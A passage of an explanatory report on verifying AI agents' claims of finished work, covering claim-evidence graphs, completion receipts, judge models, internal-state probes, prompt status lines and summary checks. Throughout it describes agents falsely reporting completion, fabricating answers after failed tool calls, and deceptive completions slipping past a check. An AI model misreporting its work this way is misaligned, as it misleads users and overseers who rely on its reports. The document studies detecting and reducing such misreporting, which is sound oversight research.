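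The support score depends on how finely the scorer divides the report into claims. If converting a file and checking it count as separate claims, the original report contains 26: 12 about converting, 12 about checking, one about the header and one about the time. The record supports 18 of them, so the same report scores 69%. Anyone comparing two agents should therefore settle on one counting rule first.

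The disclosure score depends on the quality of the record. If the harness had failed to log the kill signal, a checker would find fewer limitations, and an agent could get a better score as a result.

### LEDGER's graphs of claims and evidence

Matching claims to evidence by hand is slow when a session has hundreds of entries. In *LEDGER* (2026), Kim, Miao and Liu describe a tool that does this automatically. The tool is unrelated to the agent memory system also called LEDGER.

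The tool runs alongside Codex and copies its transcript. Ordinary software sorts the transcript into trace records, such as messages, tool calls and results. A model then groups the records into small units of work, such as a command with its output, and the units into phases such as inspecting, executing and validating. Files, patches, tables and plots appear as separate nodes in the graph.

The model also adds labelled links. "Produces" connects a command to a file it created, "checked_by" connects a change to its test, and "supports" connects evidence to a claim. A reviewer can start at a claim in the final report and follow the links back to the original records. If the report claims that the agent converted all 12 files when it saved only ten, a correct graph would lead the reviewer to just those ten files.

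Kim and colleagues tried the tool on two sessions with GPT-5.5. In the first session, the agent analysed hourly air-quality data. Its first script failed because an optional software package was missing. The graph linked that failure to the repair, the successful rerun and the final plot.

In the second, the agent added a function to NetworkX, a Python library. It checked how similar functions handle missing points in a network only after the new function had passed its tests. It then added a safeguard and another test. In its closing message, the agent mentioned one passing test run, but the graph showed which test covered which behaviour.

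These examples show how someone might use the graph, but the researchers didn't measure whether its links are correct or whether it helps people find more errors. They acknowledge that everything above the trace records is a model's interpretation and may be wrong. For example, a model that misread "file 8 ok" could draw a "supports" link from that output to the false claim, and the graph would then present the misreading as evidence.

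*Evidence-Ledger Adjudication for Claim-Evidence Traceability* (Chen, Yu and Wang, 2026) gives some idea of how often a model misjudges whether evidence supports a claim. On 2,335 claims from three fact-checking collections, an AI agent chose the right relation between claim and evidence 67.6% of the time, compared with 38.3% for the best method without an agent. The agent sent back 1,270 of the 1,435 claims that had a problem, but also 295 of the 900 that were well supported.

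Those false alarms would matter more if bad claims were rarer. If only one claim in ten had a problem and the error rates stayed the same, about three-quarters of the claims sent back would be fine. Agent logs may be easier or harder to judge than these collections, which cover subjects such as climate and medicine.

### Completion receipts

An operator can also prevent an agent from closing its own tasks. In MATRIX, Salas's system for tracking the evidence behind agents' work, each task has a definition of done. The agent submits a completion receipt with its evidence, and software closes the task only if the evidence meets that definition.

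For the twelve-file task, a definition of done could be:

```
file n is done if:
    the output folder contains file n
    and the log contains a passing check of file n
    and that check comes after the last save of file n
```

Files 1–7 meet all three conditions. Files 8 and 9 fail the first, and files 10–12 fail the second.

Salas tested receipts on an invented case in which a company takes on a new supplier. Phi-4, a small model, planned six tasks and reviewed its own plan. Salas deliberately made the evidence for one task inadequate. In all three runs without receipt checks, the workflow accepted the claim that the task was complete and closed the case. MATRIX kept the task open in all three of its runs. In a second version, MATRIX identified the missing evidence and accepted a valid second attempt.

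The test used one invented case and ran each version three times, so it shows that receipts can work as designed, but not how many false reports they would prevent. It also illustrates the limits of self-review, since the model's review produced a correct plan every time but this did not verify the work.

A bad rule can block good work. Another MATRIX rule required certain types of source document before a decision could go ahead. On 30 synthetic cases prepared separately from the rule, it correctly blocked all 23 incomplete cases but also blocked all 7 complete ones. A definition of done could fail in the same way, for instance by requiring "no warnings" from a program that always prints one.

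The software that applies the rule can fail too. In a separate experimental version of MATRIX, two of three deceptive completions got through because the model's revised answer bypassed the final check. Salas has since fixed this.

### Checking with software or a second model

The receipt check is deterministic, so the same log and files always give the same result. Deterministic checks suit questions such as whether a file exists, whether a command ended with exit code zero, or whether a file's text ever reached the model. They are fast, and confident wording in a report doesn't affect their results. But someone has to write a rule for each type of claim, and no simple rule can decide whether "the design is sound" is true.

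Smyth and colleagues combined the two methods sensibly in OverclaimBench. The AI judge received a software-generated list of the files the agent had touched, so it had to interpret the report's wording but didn't have to work out what the agent had done.

A simpler check is to give a second model the whole run and ask whether the task succeeded, but this worked badly when Advani tried it with five judge models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1. Advani scored the judges by AUROC, which here is the chance that a judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1.

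No judge scored above 0.65 on the customer-service runs, even with the full task specification. The judges tended to accept an agent's confident wording as evidence, for example when it wrote that it had processed a refund. On a scale from 0 to 1, they rated completion about 0.3 higher for runs with words such as "successfully" than for runs in which the agent admitted failure, regardless of the outcome.

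Confident closing language can't be the whole explanation, because removing the closing message raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's score only from 0.58 to 0.64. The judges did no better on AppWorld, where they saw lists of requests to apps instead of conversations and seemed to treat a long list of actions as a sign of success. The judge models are now old, and newer ones may do better.

A simple classifier trained on word patterns in labelled runs did much better, scoring 0.83 on customer-service tasks it hadn't seen. A similar classifier trained on sequences of requests scored 0.95 on AppWorld. When the customer-service classifier flagged 10% of runs, it caught 72% of the false successes, but half of its flags were false alarms.

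Advani reports that the best judge caught only 13% at the same setting, but this comparison understates how well the judge did. The published figures imply that about 45% of the runs in the judge's test were false successes, compared with about 7% in the classifier's. Flagging a tenth of the judge's runs could therefore have caught at most about 22% of the false successes. AUROC is a better comparison because it doesn't depend on how common false successes are, and the classifier still scores higher on it.

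The classifier scored only about 0.67 when trained on airline tasks and tested on retail tasks, or the reverse. Labelling 50 to 100 examples of each kind from the new area raised a similar classifier's score to between 0.79 and 0.83. A flag doesn't identify which claim is false, so someone still has to check the record.

### Signals inside the model

A language model's internal state, the numbers it calculates as it processes text, may contain signs that its report will be false. In *MCAIR*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2026) trained a small classifier, called a probe, to look for these signs in the numbers instead of the model's words.

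The researchers ran three open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters on tasks that included missing files and unavailable sources. They labelled 3,210 runs. In 940 of them, the agent falsely claimed to have completed the task as required. For each run, the probe combined the model's internal states from the first step, the two or three steps before the report, and the report itself.

The probe's AUROC was 0.91 to 0.93, compared with 0.83 to 0.84 for the best AI judge on each model. These judges did better than Advani's, perhaps because they could also read the files the agent generated and because the failures were easier to recognise. The probe can also give a warning before the agent writes its report.

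When the probe detected a high risk, the harness asked the agent to check its progress against the evidence. It did the same before accepting the final report. The share of runs with a false claim of completion changed as follows:

| Model and instructions | Without the probe | With the probe and checks |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-12B, told not to give up | 57.9% | 18.4% |
| Gemma3-12B, told to report failures | 37.7% | 14.0% |
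| Qwen3-8B, told not to give up | 80.9% | 19.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, told to report failures | 33.1% | 9.8% |

Telling the model to report failures produced much of the improvement in Qwen3-8B, without any probe. The extra requests to check the evidence may also have helped, so the table doesn't show how much the probe contributed. Most users of commercial models couldn't use the method, because it needs access to the model's internal state. It also needs labelled runs for training, and a probe for a small model may not work on a much larger one.

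### Giving the model a way to report failure

Instructions take much less effort than probes, and their wording matters. Sethi and colleagues cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's dishonest responses from 14.1% to 0.87% with a short addition to the prompt that required the model to write either `retrieval_status: OK` or `retrieval_status: FAILED` before its answer. The model had to choose FAILED if the tool had returned no usable value, for example because the result was empty, redacted or unreadable.

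With the line, responses improved on 92 of the 688 questions and got worse on one. Telling the model to verify the result, without giving it a way to declare failure, was much less effective. Responses were dishonest 6.5% of the time when the researchers added that instruction, and 4.5% of the time when it replaced the original instruction to rely on the tool's result.

The line also helped with prompts from three existing agent frameworks, but the reductions were smaller:

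| Framework | Original prompt | With the status line |
|---|---|---|
| CrewAI | 28.3% | 6.1% |
| LlamaIndex | 13.4% | 3.6% |
| smolagents | 12.1% | 5.8% |

Ordinary software can read the status line and alert the user. When the model wrote FAILED, it honestly reported the failure in at least 99.7% of its responses. When it omitted the line, it fabricated an answer nearly half the time, so a missing line should also trigger an alert.

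Every tool call in this test failed by design, so the results don't show how often the instruction would make a model reject a good value. The main results also come from one model. Gemini gave no dishonest responses when the tool returned an error status, so a harness could reduce the need for the instruction by turning an empty or redacted result into an explicit error before the model reads it.

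Reports on longer work might improve if agents had to fill in similar lines for "files not converted" and "files not checked", with "none" as an allowed answer. This is untested. OverclaimBench's prompts already asked agents to explain the scope of their reviews, yet most reports on incomplete reviews were misleading, so the harness should fill in these fields from the log where it can.

### Checking a summary before the agent relies on it

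A good instruction can't restore information that compaction has removed. *Slipstream* tries to catch a bad summary before it replaces the full history:

1. When the history becomes too long, one model starts writing a summary while the agent continues working with its full history.
2. By the time the summary is ready, the agent has usually taken two to four more steps.
3. A judge model checks whether the summary preserves the agent's plan and the facts it used in those steps.
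4. If something is missing or wrong, the system corrects the summary before the agent starts using it.

The timing is useful because the agent takes its next steps before it sees the summary, so an error in the summary can't affect them. If the harness paused the agent and then switched to the summary, later steps would depend on the summary and might repeat its error.

In tests on coding and web research, the method raised task accuracy by up to 8.8 percentage points and cut running time by up to 39.7%. In the coding tasks, its usual window covered 88% of the points where a summary error first affected the agent's behaviour. The method would miss errors that take longer to appear.

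These results measure task completion, so they don't show whether final reports became more accurate. In the twelve-file example, the judge would catch the false statement about files 8 and 9 if the agent's next steps returned to those files. If the agent went straight on to files 10–12, its steps would be consistent with the summary, so the judge would have no reason to question the statement and the user would still get the wrong report.

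### Do notes and logs improve reports?

A direct test would give the same agent the same tasks with and without work notes, vary whether it had the log at hand when it wrote the report, and score the reports for support and disclosure. None of the experiments on false reports by Smyth, Advani, Sethi, Kaynar or Xu and their colleagues makes that comparison, so they test the contrast between contemporaneous records and reconstructions only indirectly.

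In one of the most closely related experiments, Salas tested whether a model could recover the second of two corrections in a history of about 25,000 tokens. The model worked from either an extract of the stored record or a summary written by another model. In each of three comparisons, it succeeded in all 40 runs with the extract, but with the summaries it succeeded in 1, 7 and 0 of 40.

However, the extract was about 5,600 tokens long, while the summaries were limited to 400 or 800, so the difference may come largely from how much text the model received. Rewriting the extract as ordinary prose didn't change the result, so its format wasn't the reason. When the history was short enough for the model to read in full, it succeeded every time with or without the stored record. The task was also narrower than reporting on a whole run, because the model only had to recover a correction.

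OverclaimBench suggests that having the record isn't enough to ensure accurate reports, since its agents made false claims even though they normally still had their tool calls in context. Xu and colleagues' checks suggest that making an agent consult its history can help, but the harness also warned the agent of a possible problem, which may have made it more cautious.

The case for work notes is weaker still, because none of these experiments compared agents that kept notes with agents that didn't. Notes probably preserve reasons that would otherwise be lost, but an agent could also copy a mistaken note into its report, so an experiment would need to count those cases too.

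### What checking costs

The simplest checks, such as listing a folder or reading an exit code, take a fraction of a second. Advani's classifier took about a millisecond per run, compared with about four seconds for an AI judge. Building a graph like the one in LEDGER requires a model to read the session. MATRIX used 20% to 37% more model calls than the simpler workflow in a test of how it chose which policies applied. Salas didn't measure the money or people's time required.

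The larger burden is probably people's time, since someone has to write the definitions of done and investigate the false alarms. If a checker wrongly flags one in three good claims, developers will soon ignore it.

A plain summary at the end is enough when the task is short, the user can see the result, and a mistake is easy to undo. If an agent renames a variable, the developer can read the change and run the tests faster than they could check the report, so the agent only has to say where to look.

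Checking a report against the log is worth the effort when the result can't show whether the agent did the work. For example, an agent could write "I reviewed all 240 proofs and found no other errors" whether it reviewed them carefully or skipped the review. Reports are also worth checking when the run went through compaction or relied on subagents, or when they cover actions that are hard to reverse, such as payments.

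For most work in between, a sensible minimum is for the harness to add a short list to the agent's summary of files saved, checks run, commands that failed and requested items with no result. In the twelve-file example, that list would have shown all three limitations without a second model.
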